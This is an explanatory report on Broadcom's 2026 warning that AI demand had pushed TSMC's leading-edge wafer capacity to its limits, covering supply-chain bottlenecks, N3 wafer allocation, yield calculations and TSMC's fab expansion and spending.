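# Broadcom's warning that AI demand has pushed TSMC to its capacity limits

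## What Broadcom said, and how an AI chip is made

Broadcom is an American company that designs semiconductors and sells software for corporate data centres. It designs custom AI chips with and for Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Broadcom owns only a few factories and depends on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make most of its chips. TSMC is the largest foundry, or manufacturer of other firms' chip designs. On 24 March 2026, a Broadcom product director told reporters in Taipei that TSMC was reaching its production limits and that lasers and circuit boards had also run short.

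A usable AI chip requires parts and work from many suppliers, and a shortage at one can idle the others. How accurate the warning was, and for whom, depends on how these suppliers rely on one another.

### The briefing of 24 March 2026

The warning came from Natarajan Ramachandran, director of product marketing in Broadcom's Physical Layer Products division, which makes chips for sending data over copper and optical fibre. The fullest account is Lee's (2026) report for the news agency Reuters, *Broadcom flags supply constraints, says TSMC capacity a bottleneck*, which quotes him as saying that TSMC "is hitting (production capacity) limits". He said that until a few years earlier he would have called TSMC's capacity "infinite". He also said that TSMC would keep expanding into 2027, but that for 2026 the shortage had "kind of choked the supply chain". TSMC did not immediately respond to Reuters'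 request for comment.

He also described shortages of parts that TSMC does not make. Lasers were scarce even though several companies sell them. Printed circuit boards (PCBs), the layered boards of glass cloth, resin and copper that carry and connect components, had become an "unexpected" bottleneck. He gave the example of the board inside an optical transceiver, a plug-in module that turns electrical signals into light and back. The lead time for these boards, the wait between order and delivery, had grown from about six weeks to six months, and suppliers in Taiwan and China were at their limits. Many customers were signing agreements of up to three or four years to reserve supply. Still, he told the reporters he was not overly concerned, because he expected new suppliers and added capacity to ease the shortages over time.

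Wallstreetcn's *AI Computing Power's Fatal Flaw!* (2026) agrees with this account on the main points. It reports that Ramachandran named three bottlenecks (lasers, TSMC's advanced wafers and PCBs) and did not expect the small transceiver boards to become easier to get until 2027. Its figures for laser yields and factory equipment delivery times appear to be the outlet's own analysis, not Broadcom's statements.

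Broadcom gave the warning at a product briefing on what it had announced at the Optical Fiber Communication Conference, the main trade event for optical networking, which had closed on 19 March. Liu (2026) reported on the briefing for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES in *Broadcom expects optical communication supply chain capacity issues to ease by 2027*.

Later articles about Broadcom's warning tend to omit its date. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) listed optical components and PCBs as current limitations that Broadcom had identified, but gave neither a date nor a speaker. BTW Media corrected one of its own articles, which had credited the warning to Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive. Broadcom does not appear to have renewed the warning in October. According to KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle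 in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, Tan said on 12 October that the company was overcoming its wafer and memory shortages and that capital would be the biggest constraint.

Others had described a shortage at TSMC before Ramachandran did. TSMC itself called its capacity tight in January. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published on 12 March, twelve days before the briefing, described shortages of memory and of wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre process. In June, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed the part of Broadcom's warning that concerns TSMC. He told a news conference that demand had outrun what TSMC could supply, and said, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*, Taipei Times).

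### What the speaker was placed to know

Ramachandran's division sells optical digital signal processors (DSPs). A DSP sits inside a transceiver and corrects the distortion that a signal picks up in copper and fibre. In Laser Focus World's interview *Optical interconnects for AI/ML and data center networks*, Ramachandran said that his division supplies the DSP and a sister division supplies the lasers and light detectors. TSMC makes the DSPs, one model on its 5-nanometre process and another on its 3-nanometre process. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks before the briefing, Broadcom (2026) announced another 3-nanometre DSP.

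That makes Ramachandran a direct user of TSMC's advanced wafers, competing with large rivals for them. TrendForce's *Broadcom Reportedly Flags TSMC Capacity as 2026 Bottleneck* (2026) notes that Google's AI chips, which Broadcom helps design, are also made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Transceiver DSPs and Google's accelerators therefore rely on the same family of production lines.

It also explains why he called DSPs from TSMC, lasers and small circuit boards scarce, since a transceiver needs all three. In the Reuters account, he did not mention memory chips or the packaging that joins memory to processors, although both are essential to an AI accelerator. He has first-hand evidence about optical links, but weaker evidence about the AI industry as a whole. A company that sells lasers and DSPs also benefits somewhat if customers believe supplies are tight, because worried customers order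 early. However, he said he was not overly concerned, which makes the briefing seem less like a sales pitch.

Ramachandran was not giving Broadcom's financial outlook either. That is Tan's job, and on the results call of 4 March Tan had said that Broadcom had secured its advanced wafers, memory and substrates for 2026 through 2028. Ramachandran did not say that Broadcom could not deliver. His statement is compatible with Tan's, as BTW Media argues, because an industry can be short of capacity while one large buyer has already reserved its share.

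### Broadcom's business and its reliance on TSMC

Broadcom's revenue in the three months to 2 August 2026 was $29.6 billion, with 70 per cent from semiconductors and the rest from software (Broadcom, 2026). AI chips accounted for $16.7 billion. Most discussions of the company focus on the XPU, its word for an AI accelerator that it designs with and for one customer. An accelerator is a chip that performs the huge numbers of multiplications involved in training and running AI models. Google's version is the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU. Broadcom also sells the switches that route data among thousands of accelerators, and the optical parts that connect them. It presented all three kinds of product at the March conference (Broadcom, 2026).

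TSMC produced about 95 per cent of the wafers that contract manufacturers made for Broadcom in the six months to 3 May 2026, according to Broadcom's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report filed with US regulators. The figure excludes wafers from Broadcom's own plants in Colorado, Pennsylvania and Singapore, which cannot replace TSMC in making AI accelerators. The Pennsylvania plant is the only source of the indium phosphide wafers in Broadcom's fibre-optic products.

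Moving to another foundry would be slow. Broadcom designs most of its products for one specific process, typically at one particular factory, and calls getting a new manufacturer to produce them reliably "a lengthy and often expensive process". TSMC also serves Broadcom's competitors. Broadcom warns its shareholders that TSMC could give other customers priority or cut deliveries at short notice, and says TSMC has already raised prices.

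Broadcom's purchase terms give it limited protection. The company told regulators that it does not generally have long-term capacity commitments with its manufacturers and that it buys substantially all their services by purchase order, with no minimum quantities. This is a little hard to square with Tan's statement about supply through 2028, though "generally" allows for exceptions, which presumably include the reservations he described. But Broadcom also believes that its orders take up a meaningful portion of TSMC's total capacity, which makes it hard for TSMC to neglect.

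Broadcom's supply of manufacturing materials was also concentrated. Five suppliers provided more than three-quarters of these materials in the same six months, and Broadcom had no second source for some of them.

### From a design to a working data centre

Engineers from Broadcom and the customer first decide what an XPU must do, then turn that into a layout of billions of transistors and the wires between them. The layout has to fit the rules of one manufacturing process, so the choice of foundry comes early and is hard to change.

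TSMC then builds the layout on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. For each of many layers, machines add a thin film of material, project a pattern onto it with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. One wafer carries many copies of the same design. Foundries measure their capacity in wafers per month. In 2026 the shortage was at TSMC's leading-edge nodes, its newest manufacturing processes, chiefly the 3-nanometre (N3) and 2-nanometre (N2) families. These names mark generations of technology and don't necessarily match the size of any part of the chip.

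Saws or lasers cut the finished wafer into dies, the rectangular pieces of silicon that do the computing. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is called the yield. Yield matters as much as the number of wafers, because raising it from 60 to 66 per cent gives a factory a tenth more good dies from the same wafers.

A compute die needs data faster than ordinary memory can deliver it, so memory makers such as Samsung supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips. In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC places the compute dies and HBM stacks side by side on a layer of very fine wiring, which gives them thousands of short connections. TSMC calls its main method CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate.

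The substrate in that name is a small, dense board beneath the package. The contacts on the silicon side are far too close together for a normal circuit board, so the substrate's wiring spreads the connections out. The packaged chip on its substrate then goes onto a printed circuit board with components that regulate its power. An assembler puts many such boards into a rack, a cabinet with its own power supply, cooling and network switches. Broadcom told regulators that some customers have asked it to buy complete racks and lease them out.

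Large AI models need many racks working together, and copper wires lose too much of a fast signal over longer distances, so optical transceivers are used to link them. At one end of a link, the DSP prepares the electrical signal and a laser sends it down a fibre as light. At the other end, a detector turns the light back into an electrical signal and another DSP repairs it. The current generation of transceivers carries 1.6 terabits per second. Broadcom's cheaper design covers distances under 50 metres, and its longer-range design reaches up to 10 kilometres. The market research firm LightCounting, which Broadcom quoted in its March announcement, expects manufacturers to ship more than 100 million transceivers of this generation or the next over five years.

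TSMC makes the compute dies, packages them with memory, and makes the DSPs in Broadcom's transceivers. A shortage of its advanced wafers can therefore affect the supply of both the accelerators and the links between them.

### The binding constraint

When a product needs several inputs in fixed proportions, the scarcest one sets the output. Economists call it the binding constraint. If S is the supply of an input and a is the amount that each unit needs, then

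output = the smallest of S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …, Sₙ/aₙ.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the industry has these supplies in one month and wants to put as many accelerators to work as it can:

| Input | Supply in the month | Needed per accelerator | Accelerators this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working compute dies | 100,000 | 2 | 50,000 |
| HBM stacks | 480,000 | 8 | 60,000 |
| Places on the packaging line | 55,000 | 1 | 55,000 |
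| Substrates | 70,000 | 1 | 70,000 |
| Transceiver boards | 90,000 | 2 | 45,000 |

The industry can put 45,000 accelerators to work. The limit is the supply of transceiver boards, probably the cheapest item in the table. If TSMC doubled its supply of dies, the total would still be 45,000. Another 10,000 boards would raise it to 50,000, but beyond that the dies are the limit and more boards wouldn't help. Someone asking what was in short supply could therefore be told "boards" at first and "wafers" a month later, even though nothing had gone wrong at TSMC.

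Real supply chains are looser than this, because companies hold stocks and engineers can sometimes replace an optical link with a short copper one. TSMC and Broadcom can also finish an accelerator when a transceiver board is missing, although the customer cannot then connect it to the others. EconoTimes blurs this distinction when it writes that a lack of optical components and PCBs can limit the output of finished chips. Broadcom could still sell the chip, at least for a while, but it has warned shareholders that when its products go into a larger project such as a data centre, a shortage of any one component may affect its revenue.

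Strictly speaking, then, Ramachandran's three bottlenecks could not all have limited production of the same product at the same moment. They could easily have limited different companies, with an accelerator designer waiting for wafers while a transceiver maker had its DSPs and was waiting for boards. The scarcest input may not even be a component. On the September results call, Tan said that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" than it was forecasting, but wondered whether customers would manage to install the chips in time (Millward 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*, in the trade magazine CRN).

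## Leading-edge wafers: how many TSMC makes and how many AI takes

The wafers that Ramachandran called scarce come from TSMC's newest production lines. Most of its older lines were not short of capacity in 2026. On 16 July, during the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei told analysts that demand for the older processes was weak outside a few products, such as the power-management chips that AI data centres need. An accelerator designer cannot simply switch to those lines, because of the way foundries build them.

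### How foundries count capacity

A thousand wafers a month of capacity takes different machines, and much more money, on one node than on another, so wafers per month is not a uniform measure. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), in January, the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that N2 capacity costs substantially more to build than the same capacity on N3. A14, due in 2028, will cost even more.

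Each node also has its own design rules, so engineers who have laid out a chip for N3 must redo much of the work to make it on N5, the 5-nanometre family, and the resulting chip would be larger and use more power. Versions within a family also differ. Chiam and colleagues, writing for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, say the first version of N3 had yield problems and cost too much for the gain in density. TSMC followed it with N3E, which needs far fewer layers of extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced and expensive way of projecting a pattern onto a wafer. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, while Nvidia's Rubin accelerator and Amazon's Trainium3 use a later version, N3P.

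Equipment can move between nodes more easily than chip designs can. TSMC has been converting N5 equipment to N3, and its N7, N5 and N3 lines can do some of one another's work. TSMC does not list N2, which uses a new type of transistor, among the nodes that share capacity this way. Converting N5 equipment to N3 may take capacity from one AI chip to make another, because Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, which Chiam and colleagues expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, are made on the N5 family.

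Customers have to choose their node early. In January TSMC said it now starts working with them at least two to three years ahead. In July Wei told analysts that it takes more than five years to develop a technology and a product for it, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. A company that was short of N3 wafers in 2026 had few ways to move a product elsewhere that year.

### From a wafer to working dies

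The number of chips in a wafer depends mostly on the size of the die. Engineers commonly estimate it with

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4S − πd/√(2S),

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of the die. The second takes off the incomplete dies around the edge, where rectangles do not fit a circle.

An 800 mm² die is close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. For dies of that size on a 300 mm wafer, the first term is 70,686/800, or 88.4, and the second is 942.5/40, or 23.6. The difference is 64.8, which means 64 whole dies. The true number is a little lower because the formula ignores the gaps left for sawing between dies and the unusable rim of the wafer.

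Some of the 64 will have defects. The simplest yield model assumes that defects fall at random and that a single one ruins a die. The share of dies with no defect is then

yield = e^(−AD),

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of defects per square centimetre. With D at 0.1, a round number chosen for illustration and not a TSMC figure, an 8 cm² die has a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent. About 29 of the 64 dies work fully. The result is very sensitive to D: at 0.05 defects per cm² the wafer gives 43 working dies, and at 0.2 only 13.

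Large dies therefore waste more of the wafer, both at its edge and through defects. A 100 mm² die, roughly the size of a phone processor, fits on the same wafer about 640 times, and at 0.1 defects per cm² about 579 of those work. It has an eighth of the area of the large die, but the wafer yields twenty times as many good ones. When TSMC moves a wafer from phones to accelerators, it makes a few dozen large dies instead of hundreds of phone chips.

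Designers recover many of the damaged large dies by adding spare circuits. An accelerator consists largely of identical processing blocks, so the designer can include a few more than the product needs and switch off any that fail. Suppose such blocks cover 70 per cent of the 800 mm² die and the chip can lose two of them, but a defect anywhere else ruins it. The chance that the other 2.4 cm² has no defects is e^(−0.24), or 79 per cent. The chance of no more than two defects among the blocks is 98 per cent. Multiplying the two chances gives a yield of 77 per cent, or about 49 usable dies instead of 29. The proportions are invented, but they show why a chip designer's choices can affect supply as much as another production line would.

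### SemiAnalysis's estimates of the N3 shortage

TSMC began earning revenue from N3 in 2023, and for the first years phone and PC makers bought most of it. Apple used it for iPhone and Mac processors, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel followed. Chiam and colleagues attribute the shortage to the AI companies moving to N3 at nearly the same time. Nvidia is moving from the N5 family to N3 with Rubin. Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and, in much smaller numbers, Meta's accelerator have also moved to N3. AMD was already using N3, though it is putting the main compute dies of its next product on N2.

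Accelerators are only part of this demand. The processors that run alongside Rubin use N3, as do the newest network switches, including Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. Wide use of 3-nanometre DSPs, the chips that Ramachandran's division sells, also begins with Rubin systems.

The firm estimated that AI products of all these kinds would take just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027. Phones and ordinary processors take up the rest of the 2026 capacity. The firm expected N3 lines to run at more than 100 per cent of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, with TSMC getting more wafers from existing equipment and sending some steps to other factories. It did not expect TSMC to catch up with demand for another two years, mainly because TSMC lacked factory space.

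These figures come from two SemiAnalysis models. The accelerator model tracks AI chips by product and manufacturing process, and the foundry model tracks TSMC's capacity and how much of it each group of customers uses. Comparing the two gives the shortfall. The method needs forecasts of each company's chip shipments, along with die sizes and yields, and an error in any of these affects the wafer count. The percentages are informed estimates that TSMC has not confirmed. On its earnings calls, TSMC breaks down its revenue by node but does not break down its wafers that way.

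Chiam and colleagues put phone makers' share of N3 output at 437,000 wafers in 2026, which allows a rough calculation of the total. If phones accounted for all of the 40 per cent that AI does not take, N3 output would be about 1.09 million wafers for the year, or 91,000 a month. PC and other processors use some of that 40 per cent, so the true figure should be higher. If phones took 30 per cent of all N3 wafers, output would be about 1.46 million, or 121,000 a month. Across these two cases, AI would take roughly 650,000 to 870,000 wafers.

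An analyst on the July call cited a chart from TSMC's technology symposium that showed combined N3 and N5 capacity growing by 25 per cent a year between 2022 and 2027. Wei answered only that the figure was now bigger. Applying 25 per cent to N3 alone gives an estimated 1.37 to 1.82 million wafers in 2027. If AI took 86 per cent of them, it would have close to 80 per cent more N3 wafers than in 2026. Slightly more than half of the increase would come from new capacity, and the rest from capacity shifted away from phones and other products.

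### How many wafers a gigawatt takes

Cloud companies and AI laboratories describe their plans in gigawatts of data-centre power. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Converting gigawatts into wafers takes three steps, each with its own assumption. The table shows the last step with and without spare circuits.

| Step | Assumption | Where it comes from | Result for 1 gigawatt |
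|---|---|---|---|
| Power to accelerators | 1.5 kilowatts each, including a share of processors, networking and cooling | Round number, assumed | 667,000 accelerators |
| Accelerators to dies | Two compute dies of 800 mm² each | Round number, assumed | 1.33 million dies |
| Dies to wafers, no spare circuits | 29 working dies per wafer | Formulas above, 0.1 defects per cm² | 46,000 wafers |
| Dies to wafers, with spare circuits | 49 usable dies per wafer | Invented example above | 27,000 wafers |

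Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the phone industry's N3 wafers in 2026, about 109,000, would be enough for some 1.5 million additional TPU v7s, or 13.7 per wafer. At 1.5 kilowatts per TPU, a gigawatt would need about 49,000 wafers, close to the 46,000 in the table. The close match may be partly coincidental, because the firm's ratio reflects its own assumptions about die size and yield, which may differ from the ones here in ways that cancel out.

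The same 109,000 wafers would make only about 0.7 million Rubins, or 6.4 per wafer. Each Rubin needs more than twice as much of a wafer as a TPU v7, perhaps partly because the estimate includes the other N3 chips in a Rubin system. A larger accelerator also tends to draw more power, so fewer fit into a gigawatt, and a gigawatt of Nvidia equipment does not necessarily take twice the wafers.

The TPU is the better guide for Broadcom. One analyst counted roughly 10 gigawatts of data-centre capacity for Broadcom's customers in 2027. The table below uses 13.7 accelerators per wafer and compares the resulting wafer total with the lower and upper figures for N3 output that year.

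| Power per accelerator | Accelerators in 10 gigawatts | Wafers needed | Share of 1.37 million N3 wafers | Share of 1.82 million N3 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 10 million | 730,000 | 53% | 40% |
| 1.5 kilowatts | 6.7 million | 490,000 | 36% | 27% |
| 2 kilowatts | 5 million | 360,000 | 27% | 20% |

In the middle case, Broadcom's customers would need between about a quarter and a third of the N3 wafers TSMC makes in 2027. That seems possible, because with AI as a whole taking 86 per cent, half or more of N3 output would remain for Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and the makers of AI processors and switches. But TSMC is already running its lines beyond their rated capacity, so no company could expect to find several hundred thousand spare wafers. The 10 gigawatts are credible only if Broadcom reserved the wafers well in advance, as Hock Tan said in March it had.

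The table probably overstates the demand on N3, because some of the accelerators for 2027 may use N2. Its timing is also imprecise. A wafer spends months in the factory, and packaging, assembly and installation follow, so a data centre that opens early in 2027 uses chips from wafers that TSMC started in 2026. The assumption about power matters most, because halving the power per accelerator doubles the number of wafers needed.

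### What TSMC said about the gap in 2026

In its statements, TSMC described the shortage as it developed through the year but gave no wafer counts. The table shows its revenue by quarter. High-performance computing (HPC) is TSMC's category for data-centre and similar chips, including AI accelerators.

| Quarter | Revenue | HPC share | Smartphone share | N3 share of wafer revenue | N2 share of wafer revenue |
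|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $33.7 billion | 55% | 32% | 28% | none reported |
| January–March 2026 | $35.9 billion | 61% | 26% | 25% | none reported |
| April–June 2026 | $40.2 billion | 66% | 22% | 30% | 3% |
| July–September 2026 | $46.7 billion | 68% | 21% | 33% | 8% |

TSMC's HPC revenue is a poor measure of its AI accelerator sales. HPC made up 58 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2025, while accelerators made up a "high-teens" percentage, or about a third of HPC revenue. Some of the rest comes from network chips and processors for AI data centres, but TSMC doesn't say how much.

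In January, when TSMC was already calling its capacity tight, Wei said that cloud companies had begun asking it directly for capacity. These companies mostly buy finished accelerators from TSMC customers such as Nvidia and Broadcom, so their direct requests were an early sign that they saw wafer supply as the bottleneck.

On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), three weeks after Ramachandran's briefing, Wei said that "our supply is very tight" even though TSMC was bringing in equipment as fast as it could. He also said TSMC would build more N3 capacity, although it normally stops expanding a node once it reaches the planned level. This decision is stronger evidence of tight supply than Wei's description, because the new N3 lines will be a costly mistake if the demand does not last.

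His tone was milder on 4 June, after the annual shareholders' meeting. Wang quotes him as calling supply "a little bit tight", though he described the year's growth as "insane" at the same news conference. Six weeks later, on the July call, he called the gap "very big". Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said that he and other analysts were assuming that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30 to 50 per cent above what TSMC could supply, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number, so the 30 to 50 per cent range is the analysts' assumption and not a TSMC figure.

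A single figure for the shortfall might not mean much, because TSMC's estimate of demand differs from the total its customers request. Wei said on the July call that he believed every customer was telling him the truth about its needs, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For instance, two chip designers may both ask for wafers in good faith to supply the same data centre. TSMC therefore marks the total down. It also checks whether the data centres are being built on schedule, so that its chips do not end up in storage. The shortfall against what customers ask for is bound to be larger than the shortfall against what TSMC thinks they will use.

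By October investors had begun to doubt that AI companies could finance their plans. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, a report on the 15 October earnings call for the Korean outlet iNews24, gives TSMC's assessment that demand still exceeded supply after allowing for customers' finances and the electricity available to data centres. TSMC had sent a team to the United States to inspect sites and power supplies. This assessment is more useful than the earlier statements because it concerns demand that TSMC has already discounted.

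Accounts of the call differ on the outlook for supply. According to 박, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Wei said the gap was still large but he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, as customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded. He may have said both, in reply to different questions. Neither account suggests he expected the shortage to end in 2027.

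The call took place three days after Tan said Broadcom was overcoming its wafer shortage. Both statements can be true, since Tan was talking about one customer's supply and Wei about every customer's.

TSMC's output kept growing after the March warning, and faster than the company had planned. In January it forecast that 2026 revenue would rise by close to 30 per cent in dollar terms. It raised this to more than 30 per cent in April and to slightly above 40 per cent in July. In October it raised the forecast again, to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). On 2025 revenue of $122 billion, the difference between 30 and 44 per cent is about $17 billion. Some of that comes from higher prices and a shift towards more expensive products, but TSMC says that it also got more wafers out of its existing factories.

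Much of the next increase will be in N2 capacity. According to the Chinese transcript of the October call in 张's *台积电法说会*, Wei said that the N2 family's yearly capacity will more than double in 2027. The symposium chart mentioned in July showed N2 capacity growing by about 70 per cent a year from 2026 to 2028, so TSMC seems to have raised its plans. These rates come without wafer figures, and N2 started from a small base, but they are far above TSMC's usual pace. 박 reports that the company's total capacity has historically grown by a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year.

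In the latest statement, from 23 November, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, Cliff Hou, said short-term swings would not change the growth of Taiwan's chip industry, according to DIGITIMES's *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (2026). The article's headline describes advanced capacity as still short of demand. Hou had good reason to sound reassuring, because he heads the industry's trade association and was speaking at a meeting that Taiwan's premier had called to maintain confidence in the economy.

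Talk of a shortage helps TSMC justify its prices and spending, but it also gives customers a reason to try Samsung or Intel. The revenue figures support the general picture and don't depend on how anyone describes it.

### Wafers moving from phones to AI chips

With N3 full, the quickest way for a customer to get more wafers is to take over part of another customer's allocation. Phone makers have the largest allocation outside AI, and Chiam and colleagues thought in March that they were the most likely to give some up. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had placed orders expecting the number of phones sold to grow by a few per cent in 2026. But memory prices were pushing up the cost of a handset, and the firm saw signs that the industry would have to plan for a fall in sales of more than 10 per cent.

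Their estimates of what this could release are small beside the AI companies' plans. Moving 5 per cent of phone makers' N3 wafers would allow about 0.3 million more TPU v7s or 0.1 million more Rubins. Moving 25 per cent, which they present as an extreme case, would allow 1.5 million more TPUs. At 1.5 kilowatts each, those would draw about 2.2 gigawatts, less than a quarter of the 10 gigawatts attributed to Broadcom's customers. If phone makers cut their N3 wafers by 12 per cent to match an equal fall in sales, TPUs made from those wafers would draw about 1.1 gigawatts. The extra dies would also need memory and packaging.

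Chiam and colleagues go further, saying that TSMC clearly prioritises AI customers over consumer electronics. Accelerators have large dies and complex packaging, so each one brings in more money, and AI has supplied most of TSMC's growth. Wei denied this on the April call, saying that TSMC does not "play favorites". But in July he also said that TSMC was working with customers to allocate wafers among different kinds of AI chip, so it does make some choices. A foundry can favour AI in practice without having a rule to do so, if AI companies order earlier, commit to more and accept higher prices.

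The revenue table offers only limited support for the idea that AI has pushed phones out. Smartphones fell from 32 to 21 per cent of TSMC's revenue in three quarters, but nearly all of that change came from growth in HPC revenue, which rose from $18.5 billion to $31.8 billion. Smartphone revenue fell from about $10.8 billion to $9.8 billion, after recovering by 10 per cent in the latest quarter. The comparison also starts in a quarter that includes the season when phone sales usually peak.

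These figures cover all nodes, so the shift within N3 could be larger than they show. Phone makers had already planned to move their best processors to N2, and Chiam and colleagues think the shortage is speeding up the move. N2 has risen to 8 per cent of wafer revenue, which fits this account because TSMC says both phones and AI are driving demand for it. Phone makers may have left N3 before AI companies could outbid them for it. They will compete with AI companies again on N2, where AMD is already moving its next accelerator.

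## Why TSMC cannot add capacity quickly

To produce more wafers, rather than just move them from phones to accelerators, TSMC has to build new factories, known as fabs, or get more out of the ones it has. On TSMC's April call, Wei said that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up to full output. If TSMC had approved a new fab on the day of Ramachandran's briefing, it would start production between March 2028 and March 2029 and reach full output between 2029 and 2031.

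### From a decision to a working fab

TSMC does not publish how long each step takes, but its fabs in Phoenix, Arizona, give some idea because they were at different stages in 2026.

A new fab first needs land, utilities and permits. In January TSMC had just bought a second large plot in Arizona and was applying for permits for its fourth fab there. In Taiwan, Wei was worried about electricity and said he needed plenty of it to expand. TSMC also prioritizes its newest process on its Taiwanese land, because the production engineers have to work closely with the research teams there.

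Builders then put up the fab. A speck of dust can ruin a die, so most of the work goes into the clean room, a large hall with constantly filtered air. The clean room also needs a floor that doesn't vibrate and pipes for very pure water, gases and chemicals. TSMC orders the machines, which the industry calls tools, long before the hall is ready. Technicians then install, connect and tune each one.

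Engineers have to qualify the new line before TSMC can sell chips from it. They run test wafers through it and check that the results match those of an existing fab, and customers test their own chips from the line. A wafer spends months in production, so each full trial is slow. A fault found at the end may come from a machine that processed the wafer weeks earlier.

The second Arizona fab shows how long these later steps take. Its building was complete by January 2026, and TSMC planned to install the tools during the year. Volume production is due in the second half of 2027, at least about a year and a half after the building was finished.

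Output keeps rising after that as engineers install more tools and learn to remove sources of defects. For the large die in the earlier yield example, halving defects from 0.2 to 0.1 per square centimetre raises the number of working dies per wafer from 13 to 29, so a fab can more than double its output of good chips without starting more wafers. TSMC chose the Phoenix site in 2020 and did not reach high-volume production at the first fab until the last quarter of 2024, but by January 2026 Wei could say that its defect density was almost equal to Taiwan's.

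Staffing may also limit how quickly TSMC can expand. On the January call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research said he had heard that TSMC was struggling to develop enough engineers in both Taiwan and the United States. In his answer, Wei discussed construction times and productivity but not recruitment.

### The new sites

TSMC gave dates for its new N3 fabs in April. Its N2 lines were already running.

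| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | Since late 2025, with more phases to come |
| Tainan, Taiwan, new fab | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | N3 | Second half of 2027 |
| Japan, second fab | N3 | 2028 |

The Tainan date is only about a year after the announcement, so TSMC presumably had the building well under way before it told investors what the fab would make. It did something similar in Japan, where construction had begun by January, before TSMC settled on N3. Starting a building before choosing the process saves time and risks fairly little money, since tools usually account for most of a fab's cost.

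Later projects are larger but have vaguer dates. In July TSMC said it was building 13 fabs, including packaging plants, in Taiwan "over the next several years". It also added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Asked for a timetable, Wei said it would depend on the market.

TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December. The fab has no public production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If it takes Wei's two to three years, the first wafers would come between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029. *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Fab* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Donald Trump put TSMC's total Arizona investment at $365 billion at the ceremony, while TSMC maintained that it was still $265 billion. Neither figure comes with a schedule, so the difference has little bearing on the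 shortage.

### Getting more from existing fabs

The quicker ways to add capacity all avoid waiting for a new building. The largest is probably converting N5 lines to N3, which TSMC is doing in Tainan. The clean room, the utilities and many of the tools are already there, so engineers mainly have to add some machines, adjust others and qualify the new process. However, TSMC loses the N5 output and gets fewer N3 wafers in return, because a newer process generally needs more steps per wafer. If N3 needed a quarter more work on the busiest tools, for example, a line that made 10,000 N5 wafers a month would make 8,000 on N3.

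Sharing work between nodes helps because the tools in a line are rarely all equally busy. Suppose an N3 line has enough lithography machines for 100 wafers a day but enough etching machines for only 90, so it makes 90. If an N7 fab with spare etching machines takes over etching for ten wafers a day, the N3 line can make 100 without new equipment. The gain ends when the lithography machines reach capacity or the N7 fab has no spare etching capacity left.

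TSMC can get some extra output from its existing tools. Wei said in January that AI had helped TSMC's own fabs, and mentioned productivity gains of 1 or 2 per cent at no cost to the company. On the earlier rough estimate of 91,000 to 121,000 N3 wafers a month, a 2 per cent gain would add about 1,800 to 2,400 wafers a month. A new fab would add far more, but these wafers are available immediately.

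TSMC is also closing two old fabs, one for 6-inch wafers and one for 8-inch wafers, and will use the space to support its newest processes.

Wei said in January that TSMC would rely on such measures to raise productivity in 2026 and 2027, and that significant new capacity would come in 2028 and 2029. TSMC kept raising its 2026 revenue forecast even though new spending could add almost nothing to that year's output, which suggests that the measures worked better than it expected. Part of the growth, however, came from higher prices and from N2 lines that it had begun earlier.

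These measures can't keep producing gains at that rate, though, because TSMC can convert an N5 line only once, and AI chips need N5 wafers too.

### Capital spending in 2026

TSMC's budget for buildings and equipment rose during the year, but the money will mostly affect later years.

| Date of call | Budget for 2026 | Spending in the quarter just ended |
|---|---|---|
| 15 January | $52–56 billion | $11.5 billion |
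| 16 April | Towards the high end of $52–56 billion | $11.1 billion |
| 16 July | $60–64 billion | $15.7 billion |
| 15 October | $60–64 billion | $13.8 billion |

The July increase surprised analysts, who had expected $53.6 billion on average, according to S&P Global (2026). Even the original range was well above the $40.9 billion that TSMC spent in 2025. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the budget goes to advanced processes, and another 10 to 20 per cent to packaging, testing, mask making and other items.

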